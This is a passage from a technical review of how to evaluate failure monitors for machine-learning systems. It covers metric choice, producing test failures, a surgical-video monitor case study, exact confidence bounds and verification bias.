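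Turning the detector off may be right when it fails on 82% of images, but it is harder to justify when it fails on 32%. A residual hazard of zero doesn't distinguish these cases. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability with their monitors is too low for a safety-critical system.

### When one alarm affects the whole mission

Counting every case equally can hide an alarm's effect on the system. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car when the image had too little contrast or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

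One study first evaluated a monitor for a car's object detector frame by frame, counting a frame as a failure if the detector missed an object or reported one that wasn't there. It then evaluated the same monitor by collisions and by how long the car kept moving.

| Evaluation | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors per frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
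| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor catches three-quarters of the errors with little downside in the first evaluation, but in the second it prevents only half of the accidents and removes 80% of the driving time. An alarm stops the car for the rest of the simulation, so one early false alarm removes all the driving that would have followed. A real car could start again and would lose less driving time, but the frame-by-frame figures would still not show that loss.

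False alarms can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues' other example is a drone that must choose an emergency landing zone in a city. Its monitor examines the candidate zones again at higher resolution and rejects any that seem to contain a road or building. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they evaluated each candidate separately, but about a third when they evaluated the place where the drone would actually land. Rejecting a good zone can force a worse landing, so the safety gain on a single image can be negative.

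The full definitions can handle such cases because they compare what happens with and without the monitor over the rest of the mission. To make this comparison, an evaluator needs a simulator or explicit assumptions about the consequences of each alarm. Most published tests have neither and use the simple version. That is reasonable for comparing monitors, but not for deciding whether a system is safe enough.

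### Putting rival methods under one protocol

Until the early 2020s, researchers in several fields developed scores for detecting a classifier's mistakes, and each field tested its scores differently. Some measured failure AUROC on ordinary test data, while others measured how well a score separated known classes from novel ones, so researchers had rarely compared methods with the same stated purpose directly.

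*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* put them under one protocol, FD-Shifts, in which a score is judged by how well it identifies the classifier's actual errors. The benchmark used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tissue samples and house numbers. It covered ordinary test images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, image corruptions and novel classes. The novel-class tests excluded the classifier's errors on familiar classes so that the result would reflect only the novel classes. The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

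No published method beat the simple softmax baseline across the whole range of failures. The baseline, either plain or averaged over several runs of the network, was best or close to best on everything except novel classes. Scores designed for OOD detection led mainly on novel classes very different from the training data, the kind of test their developers had favoured.

Three of the benchmark's four authors were on the team that later criticized AURC. When Traub and colleagues repeated the comparison with AUGRC, many rankings changed, but still no score consistently beat the plain softmax baseline.

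*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) extended the comparison to 22 scores, using both AURC and AUGRC. It tested convolutional networks and vision transformers, two common image classifier designs, on four sets of small photographs. Softmax confidence and closely related scores again did best at detecting mistakes on ordinary images with both designs.

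The best scores for detecting novel classes depended on the network and the size of the shift. With convolutional networks, the energy score and the largest logit performed best when the new images were close to the training data. Scores based on the geometry of the features, such as the distance to a decision boundary, compared better when the images were less similar to that data. With transformers, the best scores often measured how much of an image's features was lost in compressing them to the main directions of variation in the training data.

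Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested only part of what a failure monitor has to do. They compared novel images only with correctly classified familiar ones, so every shifted image was a failure. They didn't test whether the scores would accept a foggy image that the model had classified correctly. Their results add detail to the novel-class part of FD-Shifts but don't overturn its finding about other shifts.

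They also tried to predict which scores would work for a new network without testing it on any shifted data. Their method uses eight measurements of the trained network, such as how evenly the class averages are spread in feature space, to shortlist about eight scores. They developed it on one convolutional design and tested it on another. The gap in AUGRC between the best score on the shortlist and the best of all 22 was 55–80% smaller than the gap between the strongest single score, used every time, and the best of all 22. But for ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Even with a good shortlist, an engineer still needs examples of the model's failures to choose the best score from it.

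## Producing failures to test on

When a model rarely fails, evaluators can make it fail more often by corrupting its inputs, simulating difficult situations or introducing faults. They can also count milder errors as failures, or record new data in conditions known to be hard. Evaluators who use any of these methods assume that the resulting failures resemble those the monitor will encounter in use.

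### Corrupting the inputs

Corrupting existing images takes little work because their labels still apply. The evaluator only has to run the model on the altered copies and compare its predictions with those labels. This method assumes that artificial blur makes the model fail in the same way as real blur.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested part of this assumption. The study compared the accuracy of networks that label every pixel of a street scene on artificially corrupted photographs and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. Across networks, average accuracy under 15 artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with accuracy in the real conditions. Artificial snow predicted accuracy in real snow well (0.867), but artificial fog predicted accuracy in real fog poorly (0.349),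 and brightness changes predicted accuracy at night poorly (0.270). Artificial frost predicted accuracy in real fog better than artificial fog did (0.680).

These correlations help an engineer choose a network, but they don't show that a network makes the same mistakes in both kinds of fog, or that a monitor would detect those mistakes equally well.

### Simulation and fault injection

Some failures, such as a car drifting off the road, develop over time, and altering single images is not enough to produce them. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) added night, rain and snow to a driving simulator and obtained 765 labelled episodes in which the car collided with something or left the road.

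In fault injection, an older engineering practice, testers deliberately put a fault into a working system to see whether its safeguards respond. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) adapted the practice to monitors, using a set of rules to generate 79 test sets from ordinary images. For *Guardian* (2025), Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues altered successful robot runs. In a simulator they could change the movement itself, for instance by leaving the gripper open when it should close. They could not redo recordings of real robots, so they created failures from recordings in which the robot had done nothing wrong. They either kept the images and changed the written instruction, or replaced the final image with the first one so that nothing seemed to have happened.

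A simulator can also understate or overstate the failure rate. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a small physical car on a real track with a digital copy of both, altering the camera images in the same ways. In 285 runs per setting, corruptions made the car leave the track and not recover 152 times in simulation and 191 times in reality. Adversarial attacks caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated runs and 22 of 36 physical ones.

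### Stricter criteria and harder conditions

Tightening the failure criterion adds failures without new data. This assumes that a monitor that detects mediocre outputs also detects terrible ones, but this was not true of network confidence on Mim's dental X-rays.

Recording in hard conditions avoids artificial images, though the conditions themselves may be staged. *SegSTRONG-C* (2024) contains videos of a surgical robot repeating the same recorded movements under normal conditions, with smoke from a fog machine, with fake blood and with the camera light turned down. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced 202,000 photographs taken under controlled changes in lighting and camera settings. Existing OOD detectors did not handle these shifts.

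This approach takes more resources, and someone has to know in advance which conditions are hard. Hard conditions don't always cause failures, so people must label the new recordings before using them to test failure detection. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, for instance, the networks still outlined some shifted scans well.

### Detecting the disturbance instead of the failure

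Artificially produced failures often contain traces that real failures would not have. A monitor can learn to recognise these traces, which will raise its score on any test that doesn't control for them.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, found this problem in their own data. They planted faults in records of language-model agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. One kind of fault made a step depend on an outdated version of a file. Planting it broke a pattern that held in the original records, so a simple check for that pattern detected the planted faults perfectly. They had required that no such check succeed, so they did not count results on these data as evidence.

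*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) showed that monitors can learn the traces left by error injection. In one benchmark, a model has to find the step at which an agent made an injected error. The agent's written reasoning happened to stop right after the error in 310 of 311 runs. Small language models trained on the benchmark's labels found the error at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps without moving the error, these models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. GPT-4.1, which they had not trained on the labels, lost only about 4 points.

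Failures produced by corrupting images can be identified by the corruption itself. If the model is right on most clean frames in the monitor's training data and wrong on most noisy ones, the monitor can do well just by recognising noise.

### A monitor for surgical video

*Beyond Uncertainty* (Pham, Cao and Huynh, 2026) includes two checks against this in its evaluation of TCSR-Monitor, a monitor for a network that outlines the instruments in video of robotic surgery. The network is frozen, meaning the monitor never changes it. For each frame, the monitor computes 22 numbers describing the network's confidence, the shape of the outline, how much the outline has changed since earlier frames, and image properties such as brightness and sharpness. A classifier made of decision trees turns these numbers into a score.

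The study measures the overlap between the predicted region P and the true region G by intersection over union:

IoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

It uses two failure criteria, an IoU below 0.5 and an IoU below 0.75 (equivalent to Dice scores below 0.67 and 0.86). The test set has 825 clean frames from three video sequences not used in training. The network failed on 14 frames by the looser criterion and 57 by the stricter one.

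The main baseline is entropy, which is high when the network's pixel probabilities are close to 0.5. On the clean frames, under the looser criterion, the failure AUROC was 0.877 for the monitor and 0.764 for entropy, but 14 failures are too few to establish that the monitor is better. Entropy had the higher average precision, 0.635 against 0.468. Under the stricter criterion, the AUROC was 0.793 for the monitor and 0.483 for entropy.

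Entropy's drop shows what tightening the criterion does. Its scores were the same in both tests, but 43 of the 57 failures under the stricter criterion have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.75. If a is the AUROC of the 14 severe failures against correct masks (outlines with an IoU of at least 0.75), and b that of the 43 milder ones, then

(14a + 43b)/57 = 0.483

The result for the looser criterion puts a between 0.75 and 0.81, so b is about 0.39. This means entropy was usually lower for a mildly wrong outline than for a correct one. The stricter criterion produced four times as many failures, but most were of a kind that entropy misses.

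To get more failures, Pham and colleagues applied six types of corruption, each at five severities, to all 825 clean test frames, producing 24,750 corrupted frames.

### Leaving one corruption out

They first checked whether the monitor had merely memorised the corruptions it was trained on. They trained it on five of the six types and tested it on the other, repeating this until each type had been left out once.

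| Corruption left out of training | Monitor AUROC | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.912 | 0.839 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.811 | 0.319 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.806 | 0.455 |
| Brightness | 0.801 | 0.331 |
| Motion blur | 0.779 | 0.497 |
| JPEG compression | 0.773 | 0.444 |
| Average | 0.814 | 0.481 |

A monitor trained on all six corruption types reached 0.827, so training on a corruption before being tested on it helped very little. A monitor trained only on clean frames reached 0.753.

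The test is less strict than it sounds because some of the types are closely related. When motion blur is left out, for example, the monitor is still exposed to Gaussian blur. Leaving out both would make the test harder. None of the six types closely resembles smoke or blood on the lens.

Entropy is also a weak baseline. Pham and colleagues trained another monitor on the confidence measures alone, and the full monitor performed only modestly better. Most of the full monitor's advantage over entropy therefore seems to come from learning to combine several confidence measures, with shape, motion and image quality adding a little.

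### Testing on corrupted frames only

A monitor can pass the first check just by recognising corrupted frames. The second check removes the clean frames and tests whether the monitor can identify which corrupted frames have wrong outlines under the stricter criterion. A monitor that could only distinguish clean frames from corrupted ones would score 0.5. TCSR-Monitor scored 0.946 and entropy scored 0.594.

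This control still leaves a shortcut, because heavier corruption causes more failures. If a network fails on 5% of 1,000 mildly corrupted frames and 60% of 1,000 heavily corrupted ones, a score that measures only severity has an overall AUROC of 0.81. To remove the shortcut, the evaluator has to compare frames of the same severity:

| Severity | Monitor AUROC | Entropy AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 0.807 | 0.484 |
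| 2 | 0.822 | 0.505 |
| 3 | 0.827 | 0.483 |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.366 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 0.478 |
| All together | 0.946 | 0.594 |

The monitor never scores above 0.861 at a single severity, so the 0.946 partly reflects its ability to tell light corruption from heavy. The single-severity scores are still far above chance and are better evidence that the monitor detects failures. However, they still combine six corruption types, some of which may cause more failures than others at the same severity.

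### One threshold or several

The monitor had a good AUROC but did not provide a usable alarm. With a single threshold, it raised false alarms on 8.0% of correct masks at severity 1, 40.4% at severity 3 and 8.9% at severity 5. The rate may be low at severity 5 because the masks that are still correct come mostly from less harmful types of corruption.

Pham and colleagues also set a single threshold to miss about 10% of all failures on corrupted frames. It met that target overall but missed half of the failures at the mildest severity. They then gave each severity its own threshold:

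| Severity | Failures missed, one threshold | Failures missed, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| 4 | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| All together | 10.0% | 9.9% |

The separate thresholds evened out the misses but nearly doubled the overall false-alarm rate, from 17.6% to 34.2%. At severity 1 the rate rose from 12.8% to 58.7%, so a surgeon would see an alarm on more than half of the correct masks in slightly degraded video. The starting rates differ from those in the corrupted-only test, so the two experiments probably used different thresholds. Pham and colleagues say the monitor is not ready for clinical use.

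The evaluators knew each frame's severity because they had set it themselves, but in an operating theatre the system would have to estimate severity from the image. Errors in the estimate would lead it to apply the wrong threshold.

### A second segmenter

Pham and colleagues then applied the same monitor, without retraining, to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation network. They gave SAM2 the true box around each instrument, but it still failed on 51.2% of frames by the stricter criterion, compared with 6.9% for the original network. The monitor's AUROC was 0.930, below entropy's 0.988. Under the looser criterion, the figures were 0.896 and 0.984. Entropy worked better because SAM2's pixel probabilities were uncertain when it was wrong. The original network was often confidently wrong, which is the situation the monitor was designed for. A monitor that outperforms entropy on one network therefore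 may not do so on another.

An attempt to test on a second surgical dataset failed because the software used the wrong codes for the instruments. Nearly every true mask came out empty, and every frame counted as a failure. All the usable results come from one dataset with artificial corruptions.

### Do produced failures resemble real ones?

Neither check can show whether a monitor that detects failures under artificial blur would also detect those that occur in real operation. That requires testing on both kinds of failure, and Xu and Gao had such data for language-model agents, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had collected in *AgentForesight*. For injected failures, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues replaced one turn of a successful run with a faulty one, let the agents continue and kept the run if it now failed. For natural failures, they took runs that had failed on their own and used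 several language models to propose and verify where the decisive error occurred.

Xu and Gao tested monitors on 108 injected and 55 natural failures. After each new turn, a monitor checked whether an error had occurred so far and, if so, at which turn. It was correct if it gave the right turn in its first alarm. One monitor was a simple classifier that read only the words of the current turn. Another was a probe, a linear classifier that read a language model's internal values.

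| Correct first alarms | All failures | Natural failures | Injected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 62.0% | 30.9% | 77.8% |
| Word classifier | 50.3% | 20.0% | 65.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 54.5% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3% | 54.5% | 48.1% |

The word classifier and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because about two-thirds of the failures are injected. The classifier scores 18 points higher than GPT-4.1 on injected failures and 35 points lower on natural ones. An evaluator who tested only on injected failures would choose the probe, which does much worse than either large language model on natural failures.

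The tasks may explain part of the difference. All the failures in coding tasks were injected, while most of those in open-ended agent tasks were natural. Among the 68 failures in agent tasks, the word classifier's gap between injected and natural failures shrank from 46 points to 12.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But a larger experiment on 468 failures in agent tasks again found traces of injection. For injected errors, a classifier that used the words of each turn scored 64.2%, against 44.6% for one that used only features such as the turn's position and length. For natural errors, the word-based classifier had no such advantage (58.1% against 63.1%).

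Tests on produced failures can rank systems correctly even when those failures differ from real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tests language models that trace errors in data pipelines. In its first comparison, the injected faults and ten real incidents had no fault family in common, yet the models ranked in the same order on both. Conversely, producing the right kinds of failure may not be enough to train a detector that works on real data. Pacaud and colleagues found that their simulated failures had a similar mix of causes to a robot policy's failures in the same simulator. Training a detector on the simulated failures raised its accuracy on simulated tests from 0.65 to 0.82. On real-robot data, its accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.69 on one set but fell from 0.73 to 0.72 and from 0.75 to 0.66 on two others.

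One way to limit the risk is to train on produced failures and save the real ones for the test. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) used a video-generating model to transfer the movements from recorded robot failures into scenes from successful runs, then added 75 of the resulting clips to a detector's training data. In a separate session with a real robot, this detector detected 33 of 36 failures and raised no alarms in 41 successful episodes. The best detector trained only on real data detected 28 of the failures and raised alarms in five of the successful episodes. The test used real failures, but the detection counts differed by only five.

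## How much a handful of failures can show

A test set can contain thousands of labelled cases but only a dozen failures. If the monitor catches all twelve, its measured detection rate is 100%, but a monitor that misses one failure in ten would also catch all twelve 28% of the time.

### When the monitor catches every failure

If the true detection rate is D and the failures are independent, a monitor catches all n of them with probability Dⁿ. The exact lower bound at 95% confidence is the value of D for which this probability is 5%:

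lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

If a monitor detects all 14 of 14 failures, the lower bound on its detection rate is 0.81. A monitor with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect result, so the evaluator can rule those rates out. A rate of 0.85 remains plausible, since it would give a perfect result 10% of the time. When the number of failures, n, is large, the bound is close to 1 − 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes that it has advocates in emergency medicine, where studies often observe no adverse events.

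If a monitor misses k failures, the Clopper–Pearson method sets the lower bound at the detection rate that would give a 5% chance of k or fewer misses. With 14 failures, one miss lowers the bound from 81%, its value with no misses, to 70%. The robot-failure detector in the *FailureGen* experiment caught 33 of 36 failures, or 92%, which gives a lower bound of 80%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same method to bound the share of attacks that a language-model filter misses.

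The table shows how many failures an evaluator needs to support a claimed detection rate. The last column takes the number needed when the monitor misses none and converts it to labelled cases, assuming the model fails 1.7% of the time. The surgical network failed at that rate on clean frames under the looser criterion.

| Claimed detection rate | Failures needed, no miss | One miss | Two misses | Labelled cases, no miss |
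|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 | about 1,700 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 | about 3,500 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 | about 17,600 |

The last column gives averages, so an evaluator who wants a 95% chance of collecting at least 29 failures would need about 2,250 cases. Testing a more reliable system takes far more cases. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a robot policy that fails about once in 2,800 runs, so collecting 29 failures would take about 81,000 runs on average.

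A good monitor can also fail these tests. One that detects 95% of failures has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so an evaluator who collects exactly 29 failures usually cannot support the 90% claim even though it is true.

The bound is valid only if the evaluator fixes the size of the test beforehand. A monitor that detects 90% of failures has a 4.7% chance of passing a 29-failure test. If the evaluator repeats the test on new failures until the monitor passes, up to five tests in total, the chance of a pass rises to 21%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that stopping a test because of its results requires a sequential method. The paper also stresses that the 95% is how often the method gives a valid bound over repeated tests, not the probability that this monitor's detection rate lies above the bound.

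The usual formula based on the normal distribution, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), does not work here. If the monitor catches all 14 failures, p is 1 and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that 14 failures are enough to prove the monitor never misses. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends against such intervals for small tests and discusses exact, Wilson and Bayesian intervals as alternatives.

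### The standard error of AUROC

AUROC uses every correct output as well as every failure, so a test with 811 correct frames might seem large enough. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula that shows why it isn't. For an AUROC of A, with n failures and m correct outputs,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (nm)

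Q₁ is the probability that two random failures both score above one random correct output, and Q₂ is the probability that one random failure scores above two random correct outputs. Evaluators can estimate both from the scores or use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

In the surgical test, A was 0.877, n was 14 and m was 811. Then Q₁ is 0.781, Q₂ is 0.820 and A² is 0.769, so

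SE² = (0.108 + 0.154 + 40.8) / 11,354 = 0.0036

and the standard error is 0.060. If the frames were independent, an approximate 95% interval would run from 0.76 to 0.99.

Nearly all of the numerator comes from the last term, which grows with m. The denominator also grows with m, so m cancels, leaving SE² ≈ (Q₂ − A²)/n. Ten times as many correct frames would reduce the standard error only from 0.0602 to 0.0600, while four times as many failures would roughly halve it. Hanley and McNeil's example has only 109 brain scans, but 51 are abnormal. Its AUROC is 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032, about half that of the surgical test with 825 frames.

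Entropy, the surgical study's main baseline, had an AUROC of 0.764, with a standard error of 0.075 by the same formula. The monitor's lead of 0.113 is therefore not much larger than the uncertainty in either AUROC.

### Frames from the same operation

These standard errors are still too small, because neighbouring video frames tend to share mistakes and get similar scores. All 14 failures come from two of the test's three video sequences.

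Correlation between failures can greatly lower an exact bound. Suppose a monitor caught all 14 failures in a test, but the failures came from only two sequences, and those in the same sequence were always caught or missed together. The test would then contain two independent results instead of 14, and the lower bound on the detection rate would fall from 0.81 to 0.22. Real failures are rarely so closely correlated, so the right bound would lie between these two values.

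Pham and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole sequences. They drew three sequences at random from the three available, allowing repeats, pooled their frames and recalculated the AUROC. They did this 5,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results:

| Failure criterion | Monitor AUROC | 95% interval | Entropy AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU below 0.5 | 0.877 | 0.48 to 0.99 | 0.764 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
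| IoU below 0.75 | 0.793 | 0.69 to 0.99 | 0.483 | 0.07 to 0.90 |

The monitor's interval under the looser criterion includes 0.5, so the test doesn't rule out that the monitor ranks failures no better than chance.

Even this interval needs care, because resampling three sequences can produce only ten different combinations. One of these, three copies of the sequence without failures, has no AUROC, so Pham and colleagues had to discard 195 of the 5,000 draws. Each of the other nine makes up at least 3.8% of the remaining draws on average, more than the 2.5% that the interval cuts off at each end. The limits 0.48 and 0.99 are therefore the lowest and highest AUROC that any combination of these three videos produces. They show how much the result depends on the choice of video, but the AUROC for a fourth operation could easily fall outside them. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* likewise found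 that normal-approximation intervals adjusted for clustering fall short of their stated confidence level on small datasets.

More frames from the same three operations would hardly help. The evaluator needs more operations, preferably with different surgeons and equipment. Independent trials are easier to arrange in a simulator. *CORE-RL* (2026), which applies exact bounds to the failure rates of learned control policies, draws a new initial state and new random disturbances for every episode and resets the simulator so that nothing carries over.

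### Verification bias

The discussion so far has assumed that the evaluator knows about every failure in the test. In a deployed system, people review alarms because each one requires a response, but they seldom review cases where the monitor raised no alarm. If they review only alarms, every failure they find is one the monitor caught, so its apparent detection rate is 100% however many it missed. Medical statisticians call this partial verification bias.

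Verification bias can be large even when people check some of the cases where the monitor raised no alarm. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) uses data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 also had angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis. They included 30% of the patients with a positive scan and 3.5% of those with a negative one.

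| Scan result | Diseased | Healthy | Not verified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 | 1,423 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 | 1,265 |

Among the verified patients, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases of disease, or 97.5%. The standard correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed, applies the disease rate among verified patients to everyone with the same scan result. That gives 1,423 × 195/427 ≈ 650 detected cases and 1,265 × 5/44 ≈ 144 missed ones, so the detection rate is 82%, with a 95% interval of 68% to 93%. The false-alarm rate falls from 86% to 41%, because the verified group contained too few healthy patients with negative scans.

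The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, doctors were equally likely to verify those with and without the disease. They may well have sent the sicker patients for angiography, and a method that allows for this puts the detection rate at 71%. Choosing between 82% and 71% requires an assumption about the doctors' decisions that the recorded data cannot confirm.

### Labelling a random sample of silent cases

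Reviewing a random sample of the silent cases makes that assumption unnecessary. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this and reviewing every alarm.

Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 inputs and raises 200 alarms, of which 60 are failures. The evaluator labels 500 of the 9,800 silent cases at random and finds three failures. Dividing 60 by 63 would give a detection rate of 95%, but each labelled silent case represents 9,800/500 = 19.6 cases. The estimated number of missed failures is therefore 3 × 19.6 = 58.8, and

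estimated detection rate = 60 / (60 + 58.8) = 0.51

The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the three misses. An exact 95% interval for 3 misses out of 500 is 0.12% to 1.74%, or between 12 and 171 missed failures among the 9,800 silent cases. This gives a detection rate between 0.26 (60/231) and 0.83 (60/72). The evaluator checked all 200 alarms and found 60 failures, so the alarm precision of 30% has no sampling error for these inputs.

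Labelling 2,000 silent cases and finding 12 failures would give the same estimate but narrow the range to about 0.37 to 0.66. If the 500 labelled cases contained no failures, up to 70 could still remain among the silent cases, by the exact bound that Tang and colleagues derive for this situation, and the detection rate could be as low as 60/130 = 0.46.

Tang and colleagues tested the method in 162 simulated scenarios. Treating the reviewed cases as the whole population overstated the detection rate by 0.129 on average, while the weighted estimate was too high by only about 0.005. They then tested the method on real records of breast cancer patients, using an algorithm that looks for signs that the cancer has returned. Clinicians had reviewed every patient's chart, so the true detection rate was known to be 0.63 for recurrence within three years. When the team repeatedly drew samples of 125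 patients without an alarm, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.45 and 0.87, so an evaluator with 125 reviews could still get a badly wrong figure.

### Sampling by score

Random sampling spends most of its labels on cases where the model was obviously right. The evaluator can instead label suspicious cases more often and correct for this afterwards. If case i enters the sample with probability πᵢ, each failure found counts as 1/πᵢ failures:

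estimated detection rate = (sum of 1/πᵢ over caught failures) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all failures found)

The weights correct for the uneven sampling only if every case has some chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the image-sharing company Pinterest has run daily for over a year. The system samples content in proportion to the number of views and a risk score, and adds a small constant to the score so that even content rated harmless can enter the sample.

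The method can go wrong when confident failures get low scores. Suppose 800 of the 9,800 silent cases score just below the threshold and the other 9,000 score low. The evaluator labels 400 of the 800, with weight 2, and 100 of the 9,000, with weight 90. If the evaluator finds 20 failures among the 400 and none among the 100, the estimate is 40 missed failures and a detection rate of 0.60. A single failure among the 100 would add 90 to the estimate of missed failures and cut the estimated detection rate to 0.32. Even if the evaluator finds none there, the low-scoring group could contain up to about 265 failures by the exact 95% bound.

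A common warning sign is a small effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight of each labelled case. Here it is only 118 for 500 labelled cases. Pinterest's system reports the effective sample size alongside its estimates.

### Measured savings

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, measured how much score-based sampling improves estimates of a classifier's failure rate. They compared plain score-based sampling with a version that first groups the cases, for instance by predicted class, and then samples by score within each group. An efficiency of 9 means that the mean squared error is a ninth of random sampling's with the same number of labels, so random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to match it.

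| Data | Failure rate | Labels | Efficiency, by score | Efficiency, by score within groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99% | 100 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 500 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Proprietary data | 0.44% | 2,500 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Small photographs | 18.8% | 200 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Breast cancer | 2.5% | 50 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The largest gains came on the two datasets with the rarest failures. On the breast cancer data, the score predicted the classifier's errors poorly, and sampling by score alone was slightly worse than random sampling, but grouping compensated for this. On the digits, a method that updates its sampling as labels arrive did better still, with an efficiency of 10.3 at 100 labels. The method comes from *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), which extended such sampling to whole precision–recall curves.

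Methods that reduce the labelling needed to estimate the failure rate may not do the same for the detection rate. They did in a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), where labelling 60 cases from each tenth of the score range and reweighting them cut the spread of the estimated detection rate from 0.034 to 0.014. Tang and colleagues tested an optional second stage on real patients, labelling more cases in the risk groups where a pilot sample suggested most misses lay. For three-year recurrence, its typical error was 0.137, compared with 0.136 for simple random sampling. Even the best allocation, chosen with full knowledge of the misses, would have reduced the variance by only about 7%. The algorithm had already rated all the silent cases as low-risk, and its score gave little further help in finding the misses among them.

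Other methods save much more by generating test cases. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave language models school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. Failures were concentrated on a few values. On a juggling problem, 82% of one model's errors occurred when the fraction was 2/7. The method starts with random problems, samples more often from the values that caused failures, and reweights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the best case, random sampling needed 156 times as many model runs for the same precision. But Kim and colleagues reported only combinations of model and problem on which they had found enough failures, so the figure does not describe systems whose failures are too rare to find.

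*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studies language models that developers have fine-tuned to suppress a fault, such as writing insecure code. The method reverses the effect of fine-tuning on the model's word probabilities until the fault is common enough to measure, then extrapolates back to the fault's rate in the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 labelled outputs, it estimated failure rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

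These two methods estimate how often a model fails. An evaluator could also run a monitor on the failures that Kim and colleagues' method finds, since the model is unchanged and the weights are known. The failures of an altered model are less suitable because they may be easier or harder to detect than the original model's.

### When the labels are wrong

Rare failures also make labelling errors more serious. If a share θ of cases are failures, and the labeller recognises a share r of them but wrongly marks a share e of the correct outputs as failures, the measured failure rate is

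rθ + e(1 − θ)

Dobi and colleagues point out that if both θ and e are 0.1%, about half of the apparent failures are labelling mistakes. Labelling mistakes also matter for the silent cases in the example above, where the estimated failure rate was 0.6%. A labeller who wrongly marks 0.2% of correct outputs as failures would produce, on average, one of the three apparent misses. Removing that miss would raise the estimated detection rate from 0.51 to 0.60, so a second person should check every apparent miss.

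### Reporting an unsettled result

A wide interval can still show whether a monitor meets a requirement. If a system needs a monitor that detects at least 90% of failures, the interval of 0.26 to 0.83 is enough to reject this one, although it leaves open whether the monitor catches more than half. The evaluator should therefore state the required rate before the test, then report whether the whole interval lies above that rate, the whole interval lies below it, or the test is inconclusive.

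One monitor may be better than another even when a comparison between them is inconclusive. In the surgical study, the intervals for the monitor and entropy overlap heavily, but the overlap alone doesn't show which is better, because both AUROCs come from the same frames and may rise and fall together across resamples. It is better to calculate the difference between the two AUROCs in each resample and report the interval for that difference.

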